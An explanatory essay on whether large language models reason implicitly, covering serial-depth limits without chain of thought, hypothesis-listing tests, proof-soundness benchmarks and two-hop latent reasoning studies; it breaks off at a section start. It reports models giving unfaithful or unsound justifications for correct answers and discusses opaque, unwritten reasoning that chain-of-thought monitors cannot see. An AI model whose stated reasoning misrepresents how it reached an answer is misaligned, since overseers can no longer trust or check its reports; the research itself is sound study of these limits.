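# Whether Large Language Models Reason Implicitly, and Whether Emulated Reasoning Is Good Enough for High-Stakes Use

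## What implicit, explicit and emulated reasoning are

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reasoning is explicit when a model writes out intermediate steps before the answer, and implicit, or latent, when it computes those steps internally and writes only the answer. Emulated, or simulated, reasoning is any processing that produces the outputs of reasoning, whether or not it is actually reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much of each chatbots do, and about whether the difference matters when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

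### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about the class to the vector for "it". A second operation then transforms each vector separately.

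After its last layer, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get the highest probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next one. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

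Training sets the numbers that determine what each layer does. An algorithm first adjusts them, over trillions of words, to improve the prediction of the next token. Further training on sample conversations and human ratings then turns the predictor into a chatbot. Nobody writes rules of inference into the network by hand, but it may still contain some. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because its training rewarded predicting tokens. The training goal shaped the network, but researchers still have to investigate how the network gets its predictions right.

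### Why writing steps down allows more of them

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed but never what layer 30 computed, even for an earlier token. A result from near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model emits it as a token, which the next pass takes in at the first layer. The text a model writes between the question and its answer is its chain of thought, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes as a form of working memory.

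Suppose someone rearranges five cups through a long list of swaps, and a model must work out their final order. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. No known method can find the final order in a fixed number of parallel stages for lists of any length, and computer scientists conjecture that none exists. A model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to work with, but if it writes down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to handle one swap at a time.

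Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. (The transformer is the network design described above, and nearly all leading models use it.) Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can perform in sequence. With $T$ written steps, that number rises to $T$. Under modest assumptions about numerical precision and vector size, a transformer of fixed depth can then compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. The team also trained networks on four tasks. One, addition in modular arithmetic, is easy to do in parallel. On the other three, which included a version of the cup problem, networks without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while networks with one succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The proofs are about what a transformer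 could compute under some setting of its weights, so they set an upper limit on unwritten reasoning but don't show how close any actual chatbot comes to it.

Where the ceiling lies is something researchers can estimate. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models their upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer. Let $L$ be the number of layers, and let $v$ and $s$ be the base-2 logarithms, rounded up, of the length of the vectors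 and of the number of tokens in the text. The depth $D$ is then roughly

$$D \approx L\,(17 + s + 4v)$$

For a model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, $v$ is 12 and $s$ is 17, so the bracket is 17 + 17 + 48 = 82 and the depth is 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the length of the vectors adds about 5 per cent to the depth, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplication, so thousands of operations do not amount to thousands of steps of an argument. Among open models that use a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth had grown only slowly in recent years.

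In 2022 researchers found that models do better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step thinking, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The training rewards correct final answers and mostly doesn't grade the steps. In an example from Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, a reasoning model is asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The first attempt stays in the text, so the model can take account of it as it writes the rest.

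Some newer designs allow more reasoning to go unwritten. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it emits a token. In Raschka's example, the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops part of its network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But looping may not be the main cause of the change users have noticed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributed some of the change to better pretraining, which has made models much more capable even with no written reasoning. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve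 hard competition maths "entirely in its head".

### The formal definition

In their survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of reasoning with one pair of formulas. Given an input $x$, a model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ first produces $M$ intermediate steps, $z_1$ to $z_M$, and then an answer $a$:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

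The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the item on the left from the probability distribution on the right. The steps depend on the question, and the answer depends on both the question and the steps. Each step $z$ may be text, a vector inside the network, or the output of a layer. The reasoning is explicit if the model outputs the steps as text along with the answer $a$, and implicit if it outputs only $a$.

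Reasoning can be explicit even when it is hidden from the user, so the survey's description of this as a difference in what the user can see is not quite right for commercial products. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since the first version of o1, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now do the same. The model still produces the steps as text and takes them back in as input, even when the user gets only a summary or the answer.

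A bigger problem is that the definition assumes internal states are reasoning steps. Its detailed form requires a sequence of internal states followed by an answer, and every transformer forward pass has internal states. Read literally, the definition would count an answer recalled whole from memory as implicit reasoning. To distinguish reasoning from such recall, it would have to require that some of those states carry an intermediate result and that the answer depends on it.

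Engineers also use the term more narrowly. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) treats "latent" and "implicit" as synonyms, but uses them for models specially designed to feed a vector back into the network in place of a token, for several rounds, before producing any text. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes these designs from "vertical" methods, in which the computation happens in the model's ordinary hidden states, from layer to layer. The dispute about everyday chatbots is mostly about the vertical kind.

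### One question, four routes to the answer

Many questions, unlike the cup problem, are simple enough for a single forward pass. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, and a network with dozens of layers has enough layers for both. The answer is Austin, and a model could arrive at it in at least four ways.

1. It has memorised the answer. The training text contained this question, or one very like it, followed by "Austin", and the network reproduces the pairing.
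2. It takes a shortcut, a learned association that gives the right answer without the intermediate step. Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" turn up together often enough in the training text that the first and last call up the second. Nothing in the network stands for Texas along the way.
3. It computes the step and leaves it unstated. Earlier layers get from Dallas to Texas, and later layers get from Texas to Austin. "Texas" is here the bridge fact, the intermediate result that links the two halves of the question.
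4. It writes the step: "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin."

The first three routes can produce the same output, "Austin". Even the fourth output is ambiguous, because a model could reach Austin by the shortcut and write the sentence about Texas anyway. But the routes can give different answers when the question changes. If the chatbot is told to suppose that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, a model that goes by way of Texas can answer "Houston", while the bare association still yields "Austin". Researchers have built tests on such variations and have looked inside networks for the bridge fact. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled evidence that models sometimes recall and use a bridge fact before writing any step.

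Memorisation can account for any single answer a language model gives, but not for all of them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later known as Blockhead, that converses by looking up replies in a giant database of every possible exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a lookup table can replace any computation, however long, with a shallow one, but the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the input. Language models have nowhere near that much storage, and Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the models produce text found nowhere in their training data. Language models therefore don't work like Blockhead, though they may still rely on a large stock of shortcuts.

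### Three questions about the steps

Arguments over whether chatbots reason often conflate three questions: whether intermediate steps occurred, whether the model stated them, and whether its statement matches what produced the answer. An explanation that does match is faithful. An explanation is valid if its steps support the conclusion, whether or not the model used them. If the model wrote the sentence about Texas after taking a shortcut, the sentence is valid but unfaithful.

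Conversely, a model can faithfully explain how it reached a correct answer even though the rule it used is false. Suppose a model picks Austin as the capital of Texas by the rule that a state's capital is the city with its leading public university, and says so. By the same rule, it would pick Urbana-Champaign over Springfield in Illinois. Such a rule is a hypothesis, meaning a law, regularity or assumption from which an answer follows when combined with the facts of the case.

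Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are more accurate than their predecessors, that the text they generate is not necessarily faithful, and that much of it can be cut. These findings don't show whether the models reason, because all three could be true of a model that reasons well internally but describes its reasoning badly, or of one that never reasons.

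### Emulation and high stakes

A system emulates reasoning over a range of questions if it gives the answers that reasoning would give, however it produces them. All four routes do this on the Dallas question. The range matters because a shortcut that works for Dallas may fail for a small Texan town that rarely appears in print, and a system that emulates reasoning on exam questions may not do so on cases the exam leaves out. Quanta's writer compares the vocabulary to horsepower, which measures an engine's output without implying that the engine contains horses. Whether good enough emulation is reasoning depends on what reasoning requires, which philosophers disagree about.

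A use is high-stakes when a wrong answer does serious harm that is hard to reverse. Examples include calculating a drug dose that a nurse is about to give and giving advice that leads someone to miss a legal deadline. The same model can also have low-stakes uses, such as answering pub quiz questions. The stakes also depend on whether someone checks the answer. If a pharmacist independently works out the dose before anyone gives it, a wrong answer from the chatbot may waste only a few minutes.

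One side in the dispute over chatbots argues that a model that keeps giving correct answers must be reasoning implicitly, or emulating reasoning well enough that the difference does not matter. The other side replies that when errors have serious consequences, correct answers are not enough reason to trust a model whose reasoning nobody has seen stated.

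## Correct answers backed by wrong hypotheses

Both sides of this dispute appear in *A criterion for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) by Vervoort, Mizyakov and Ugleva, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. The current version dates from June 2026, but the researchers ran the experiments in 2023, on ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. Anyone can repeat the test on a newer chatbot by asking a question and then asking for the hypotheses from which the answer follows.

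### Hypothetic-deductive reasoning

Vervoort and colleagues describe problem-solving as hypothetic-deductive reasoning, in which the reasoner hypothesises that a certain theory applies to the problem, then deduces the answer from that theory and the facts of the case. They count any coherent set of hypotheses as a theory, including everyday regularities and social norms as well as the laws of physics.

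Their example is the question of why a certain gas has a pressure of 0.03 bar. A physicist hypothesises that the gas law applies, which gives the pressure $P$ in terms of the amount of gas $n$, its temperature $T$, its volume $V$ and a constant $R$:

$$P = \frac{nRT}{V}$$

Suppose 0.012 moles of gas fill a ten-litre vessel (0.01 cubic metres) at 300 kelvin. In these units $R$ is 8.314, so the pressure should be 0.012 × 8.314 × 300 / 0.01, or about 2,990 pascals (0.03 bar). The pressure the physicist deduced matches the gauge reading and answers the question.

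The philosopher Carl Hempel described scientific explanation in much the same way, as the deduction of an event from laws and particular facts. Vervoort and colleagues think ordinary thought follows the same scheme. Someone who decides to buy flowers for Anna may be relying on a wish to impress her and on the regularity that flowers usually make a good impression. People seldom state or even think of such hypotheses, but they can usually produce them when asked why. Vervoort and colleagues therefore treat the ability to list one's hypotheses as necessary but not sufficient for explicit hypothetic-deductive reasoning. The reasoner must also be able to deduce the answer from the list, which they consider harder to test.

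### Ten questions and a melted ice cube

A chatbot can answer a textbook question by copying from the web, so Vervoort and colleagues wrote ten questions they thought unlikely to appear in any training text. Most combine elementary physics with everyday knowledge. In one, two gentle forces stretch a leaf without breaking it. Someone puts a caterpillar on the leaf, and fifteen minutes later the leaf breaks. GPT-4 attributed the break to the caterpillar's weight and movement, overlooking that caterpillars eat leaves.

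After each answer, the researchers asked the model to reason step by step and "list all the hypotheses and laws of nature you use". GPT-3.5 had answered two of the ten questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered four correctly or nearly so. GPT-4 listed acceptable hypotheses for three of those four. Its lists always had some logical connection to its answers, even when the answers were wrong. In one question, GPT-4 had to lower the water level in one of two heated buckets by moving ten shirts around. Dipping the shirts in and taking them out would have worked, but GPT-4 proposed wrapping them round a bucket as insulation, and supported this with an orderly list of points about heat transfer and evaporation.

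The remaining correct answer was to a question about five cubes, A to E, each 1 cm wide and touching the next in a row on a table. Cube C is ice, the others are wood, and the room is at −5 °C. Someone hammers a nail through E deep into the table, warms the room to 20 °C for an hour, and then pushes A to the right as far as it will go. Which cubes move, and how far?

C has melted and left a gap of 1 cm. A and B slide 1 cm, until B touches D. D cannot move because E is behind it, and the nail holds E in place. So A and B move 1 cm while D and E stay where they are, and GPT-4 said exactly that. When the researchers asked for its hypotheses, it gave these:

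1. The ice melts, because the room is above 0 °C.
2. A pushes B and B pushes C, in keeping with Newton's third law.
3. The melted cube leaves a gap between B and D, so D and E do not move. The water is too weak to carry the force across.

GPT-4 left the nail out of both the list and its original answer. The push from B to C is irrelevant because C is no longer there. The gap explains why D stays still before B reaches it, but B then presses on D, and without the nail D and E would slide too. GPT-4's hypotheses imply that A and B move 1 cm whether or not there is a nail, which is false. Vervoort and colleagues remark that if a person gave these reasons, nobody would credit them with understanding or correct reasoning.

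However, a model can use a hypothesis that isn't on the list. The researchers could have checked whether the model used the nail by asking the question again without it, since a model that had ignored the nail would still have said 1 cm.

### Right predictions, wrong causes

The paper's other test, on finding causes, gives more cases of the same kind. Vervoort and colleagues regard finding causes as a simplified form of hypothetic-deductive reasoning, because you need a theory to work out what would have happened if some event had not occurred. For the test, they described 26 diagrams in words. The diagrams show events that trigger or block one another, and many come from a book on causation by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall.

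In the simplest diagram, C triggers D, and D triggers E. A would trigger B, and B would also trigger E, but C blocks B. When A and C both occur, E occurs because of C and D. A contributes nothing, since C blocks its only route to E. GPT-4 correctly identified both the outcome and its causes. In a variant where B would prevent E instead of triggering it, GPT-4 again correctly predicted that E occurs, but it wrongly named A as one of the causes.

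GPT-4 correctly predicted whether the last event would occur in 24 of the 26 diagrams, but found all the causes in only 13. In 11 diagrams, it made the right prediction but gave a wrong or incomplete account of the causes, although the researchers marked two of those accounts partly correct. GPT-3.5 found all the causes in one of 21 diagrams. GPT-4 did not find all the causes in any of the five most complex diagrams. Those five were also absent from Paul and Hall's book, so it could have failed because they were complex or because they were unfamiliar.

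The marking depends on what counts as a cause. On a common definition, C causes E if E would not have occurred without C. But in the simplest diagram, removing C unblocks B, so A triggers B, B triggers E, and E occurs anyway. C is therefore not a cause of E by that definition, although most people would probably say it is. Vervoort and colleagues added a clause that keeps B blocked when one imagines removing C. Their definition agrees with their intuitions in all 26 diagrams, but they had those diagrams in mind when they wrote it.

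### The exchange about "good enough"

Vervoort and colleagues raise an objection to their own test, that chatbots that answer correctly without listing the correct hypotheses may already be reasoning implicitly, or at least emulating such reasoning, "which is good enough". They accept that chatbots often answer this way, but reply that explicit reasoning, "or its emulation", seems imperative for high-stakes use, and that trust may not be warranted while the reasoning stays implicit. They defend this in a few sentences and don't say what would warrant trust.

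They object to reasoning that nobody can inspect, not to emulation itself. They judge intelligence by the ability to solve problems, and they say this largely removes the distinction between mastering a type of reasoning and emulating it. To meet their criterion for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, a system need only emulate explicit hypothetic-deductive reasoning at expert level across a wide enough range of fields. They would accept a chatbot that always listed the right hypotheses and deduced its answers from them, even if it was only emulating reasoning.

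Vervoort and colleagues also hold machines to a different standard from people. Someone who has just been bitten by the neighbour's dog knows at once what happened, without consciously working through any hypotheses. The researchers suppose that the hypotheses may still exist somewhere in the brain, but they say that machines may need explicit steps, especially where someone has to justify or explain the outcome.

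### What the 2023 tests can support

The physics test contains only one clear case of a right answer with wrong hypotheses, the ice cube question. Vervoort and colleagues say that such examples "can be multiplied at will", and the causal test makes that plausible, but ten questions are too few to show how common they are. Ten questions also give only a very rough estimate of the overall success rate. If they were a random sample, four correct answers would be compatible with a true rate between about 17 and 69 per cent.

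The researchers wrote the questions and reference answers and did the marking themselves, and at least one mark is debatable. In that question, two vessels joined by a tube and full to the brim stand above a chemical that burns on contact with water, and the task is to start the fire with a vertical force. The researchers' solution was to raise one vessel so that the other overflows. GPT-4 proposed pushing one down, and they marked it wrong. But if that vessel has room to sink, its rim drops below the water level in the other one, and water spills over the lowered rim and starts the fire. GPT-4 wrongly expected the other vessel to overflow, so a more generous marker could count this as a second right answer with a wrong hypothesis.

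Vervoort and colleagues also had no human control group that was given the same questions and the same request for a list, although they expected people with minimal training to do better. People leave out obvious assumptions too. For example, the researchers' own five hypotheses for the ice cube do not include a flat table, which GPT-4 had mentioned in its first answer.

Finally, GPT-4 wrote each list after its answer, so even a valid list need not be faithful.

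In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) reached a more favourable verdict on the same generation of chatbots. He found that, in many domains, ChatGPT could form explanatory hypotheses and judge which was best, and he rejected the claim that such models cannot explain or reason causally. The two verdicts are compatible, because a model can propose good explanations for events and still give a poor account of the hypotheses behind its own answers.

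### Grading the steps of thousands of solutions

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should grade the validity and faithfulness of a model's written steps as well as its final answer. One example is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who "wanted to go to where the people were". The right option is "populated areas", which a model can pick just by linking the word "people" to "populated".

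Logic puzzles make reasoning steps easy to check. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, generated new true-or-false puzzles that took one to three deductions, used rules that are false in the real world, and included irrelevant statements. Software then compared the models' written steps with a correct proof. Responses that contained correct reasoning were more likely to reach the correct answer. Yet without special instructions, GPT-4 in December 2023 usually wrote just "True" or "False" and was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. McGinness and Baumgartner take such short answers as a sign that the model used no reasoning. The short answers rule out explicit reasoning, but the model could still have reasoned implicitly to achieve that score.

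In mathematics, the gap between answers and steps was wide in 2025. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, commissioned 200 new problems from olympiad medallists for a test called IneqMath. Each problem asks either for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions. A simple problem of this type is to find the largest $C$ for which

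$$a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$$

holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives 2 ≥ $C$, so $C$ cannot be more than 2. A model that tries a few more pairs, finds no lower limit and answers "2" is right, but it has not shown that 2 works for every pair. The missing step is that $a + b - 2\sqrt{ab}$ equals $(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2$, which is never negative.

Sheng and colleagues used language models as judges, with one checking the final answer and four others looking for generalisation from a few examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and arithmetic errors. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five checks. On average, the 29 models tested got 43 per cent of final answers right, and 5 per cent of their solutions were sound. Logical gaps were the most common fault, appearing in 85 per cent of solutions, followed by generalisation from examples in about 60 per cent. Fewer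 than 7 per cent had arithmetic errors.

The public IneqMath leaderboard has later results, up to models from August 2025. The last column of this table is the number of sound solutions divided by the number of right answers. Where a model has several entries, the table uses the one with the most sound solutions.

| Model | Date | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
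|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Grok 3 mini | February 2025 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

Grok 4 gave the most correct final answers of any model on the leaderboard, but 20 entries rank above it for sound solutions. Someone choosing a model by its final answers would therefore have picked one that seldom justified them. Raising the token limit helped some models a lot. GPT-5's share of sound solutions rose from 28 per cent with a limit of 10,000 tokens to 47 per cent with 30,000, but a higher limit did not improve o1's results.

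Some failed solutions contain no false statements but have a logical gap, a step that the model did not write or justify. The model may have taken that step implicitly, but graders of proofs deliberately give no credit for implicit steps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reproduces the instructions that MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, gave for a Hungarian university contest. In them, MathArena warns the model that if it does not properly explain a step, the judge will assume that it cannot.

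Model judges also make mistakes. The four judges that check steps in IneqMath agreed with human markers between 71 per cent of the time, for arithmetic, and 96 per cent, for logical gaps and rounding. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level mathematics, describes a correct proof that Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted. GPT-5 rejected it because of an unjustified clause, even though its own output acknowledged that the proof never used the clause. In the ice-cube list, the force from B to C is a similarly harmless extra. The missing nail is more serious, because the answer does not follow without it.

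### How far the gap has closed

On olympiad problems, the best systems have closed the gap between finding correct answers and writing valid proofs. The gap was still wide in early 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts marked models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25 per cent of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5 per cent. But in contests that ask only for a number, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already scoring about as well as the top human competitors.

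That summer, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Наздогнав людей...* (2026) that RedNote said it allowed no human intervention and the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned perfect scores.

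Google's results suggest that its system's proofs had caught up with its answers by 2025. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the system that earned 35 points, or 83 per cent, at the olympiad scored 80 per cent on a separate set of olympiad-style questions with short answers. The comparison is loose because the problems were different, but a year earlier o1 and its contemporaries would have scored far lower on proofs than on short answers.

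In research mathematics, a gap remains between correct final answers and complete proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025) has since added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which gave a complete solution in 49 per cent of cases and the right final answer on 75 per cent of the 45 questions that have both a checkable answer and a graded proof. The two percentages cover different sets of questions, so the 26-point difference is only approximate. In June 2026, expert graders judged six or seven of the best system's ten research-level proofs to be correct, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The graders accepted proofs with minor, easily fixable flaws, as mathematics journals do, and the count is uncertain because some answers were borderline.

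Outside mathematics, the steps can be better than the final answer. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions for *Omanic*. One asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of possible three-person committees from seven candidates. The steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael, which was founded in 1933.

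With a chain of thought, GPT-5.4 answered 71 per cent of the full four-option questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 73 per cent. Without one, they scored 49 and 55 per cent. When Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on each step separately, with the correct results of earlier steps supplied and a chain of thought allowed, it got at least 92 per cent right on each of the first three steps and 80 per cent on the last. Even on questions where the models could answer all four steps separately, they gave the right final answer only about 60 per cent of the time without a chain of thought, so they often failed to combine facts they knew without writing out their reasoning. But testing steps separately shows only which steps a model can do when asked, and a model that answers the full question correctly may not have taken those steps.

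*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contains the closest recent equivalent of the hypotheses-listing test. Models first judged whether a proof was correct. In a harder version, they also had to explain every step of any proof they accepted, stating which part of the expression changes, where it is, what replaces it and which equation permits the change. The equation corresponds to the hypothesis. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 98 per cent on verdicts alone to 76 per cent with explanations, and GPT-5.2's fell from 97 to 82. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 5, from 98 to 93.

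Lucky guessing explains little of this, because a model that gets 2 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts wrong has probably guessed right on only about another 2 per cent. Models may have lost some points by misstating where in the expression a step occurs, even though they understood the step. They may have lost others by recognising a correct proof without checking each step. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave a correct explanation for a correct verdict, while its predecessor failed to do so more than a fifth of the time.

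## Telling unstated reasoning from recall and shortcuts

A chatbot that answers correctly without writing any steps may have reasoned implicitly, or it may have remembered the answer. The AI researcher Owain Evans illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

for any whole number $n$ above 2. When GPT-3.5 has to say immediately, with no chain of thought, whether the theorem is false, it answers "No". The proof runs to more than a hundred pages, and Evans is confident that the model did not evaluate it before answering. He suspects that the model pools what many human texts say, giving more weight to the kinds of source that training has favoured as truthful. If someone then asks the model for reasons, it may give some, but they are not why it answered "No".

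Most people who know that the theorem is true also learned that from someone else, which works well for a famous theorem but doesn't help with a question that no source has answered. Evans gives the example of asking whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell. Few texts compare the two men, so a model probably has to recall both birth years (1890 and 1903) and compare them. GPT-4 struggled with such questions when the years were close together. But a model that knew neither year would still be right half the time by guessing. A tester therefore has to rule out memorised answers, associations between the answer and a word in the question, and lucky guesses before counting a correct immediate answer as implicit reasoning.

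Recall and shortcuts are hard to exclude together. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, had models indicate their answers by their choice of language. In a typical item, the model must respond to an unrelated task in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The first word of the response reveals the answer, so the model cannot write out steps beforehand. GPT-4.5 did best of 18 models, choosing the right language in 75 per cent of 4,000 items.

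English was never the right choice in that test, so a model that always switched languages would have scored 100 per cent. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran 800 more items in which English was right, and the models averaged 86.5 per cent. A model that ignored the condition could not do well on both sets. But many items need only one remembered fact, such as that sound travels faster in solids than in gases, and the researchers could not rule out that models used rules of thumb on other items.

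### The two-hop test

Questions that chain two facts, like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, allow tighter controls. Researchers call them two-hop questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, explain the design with a question about the actress Scarlett Johansson:

1. Check the first fact. The model has to complete "Scarlett Johansson was born in the year" with 1984.
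2. Check the second fact. The model has to name the United States as host of the 1984 Summer Olympics.
3. Ask the composed question, which is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Johansson's birth. The bridge fact, 1984, does not appear in it.
4. Forbid written steps. The model gets an instruction to fill in the blank and nothing else, and the tester discards any response that mentions 1984 on the way to the answer.

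The score counts only questions for which the model knows both facts, since a model that doesn't know when Johansson was born has nothing to combine. If $N_{\text{facts}}$ is the number of questions for which it gets both facts right, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number for which it also gets the composed question right, the score is

$$C = \frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{facts}}}$$

Yang and colleagues call this latent composability. The Johansson question would be a bad test item. She is American, so "United States" appears near her name in many texts, and a model could associate the two without working out her birth year, 1984. It could also guess a country that often hosts events, without using her name.

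Yang and colleagues excluded the association by searching about 4.8 billion public documents and dropping every question whose first and last terms appeared together in any of them. They excluded the guess by removing the name, asking about the year in which "the person" was born, and dropping the question for any model that still answered correctly. They also left out comparisons like Eisenhower and Orwell, because guesses are too hard to detect when only two answers are possible. Models scored about three times as high on a version of the test that Yang and colleagues built without these controls. In an earlier, widely used set of two-hop questions, 85 per cent had a first and last term that appeared together in a single public collection of training text.

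With the controls in place, GPT-4o combined two facts it could recall in only 7.6 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.4 per cent. GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent when it could write a chain of thought. Without one, its score varied greatly with the type of bridge fact. It scored 84.5 per cent when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but 5.7 per cent when the bridge was a year. Of the 7,232 questions in the test, 6,975 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, so the average almost entirely reflects the year questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because training text contains more facts about them, often side by side or already combined.

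Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training text, so public documents had to stand in for it. For the small open model OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues had all the training text in the order the model saw it. They found 110 questions combining two facts for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it learned the separate facts before it began to combine them. No training text had contained the first and last terms together, so memorising the pairing can't explain these 12 cases, though they are few.

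### Invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem of unknown training text by inventing facts. They wrote 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned four models on these facts (gave the finished models further training on a small set of texts). For 450 chains, the texts also included the composed question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the texts included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the composed questions for the test.

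All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They could usually combine the facts in a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also inspected the probabilities that the two open models gave to each city, and the right city was hardly more probable than one from another chain of facts.

One possible reason is the order of the layers. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it retrieves Hay's name too late in the forward pass to look up where she was born. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance, and the model should be able to complete those if order were the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model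 still failed. Training it to represent the bridge fact partway through the network did not help either.

The models succeeded more often in three easier settings. In one, both facts appeared in the same training document. That success is ambiguous because the first and last terms then occur together, so the model can learn to associate them directly. In another, the prompt contained both facts among unrelated ones, so the model had to combine them but did not have to recall them.

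The third setting gives the strongest evidence for implicit reasoning. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for example that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked about Scala's creator, whom the model could know from its original training. No text had connected Nadia with that person, so the model could not have recalled the answer or reached it by association. Across 63 kinds of question, Llama knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required combining the two. A small model from 2024 could therefore combine facts without writing out the intermediate step, though it failed on most of the questions for which it knew both facts.

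### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Three papers from 2026 help explain why a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but can't combine two invented ones.

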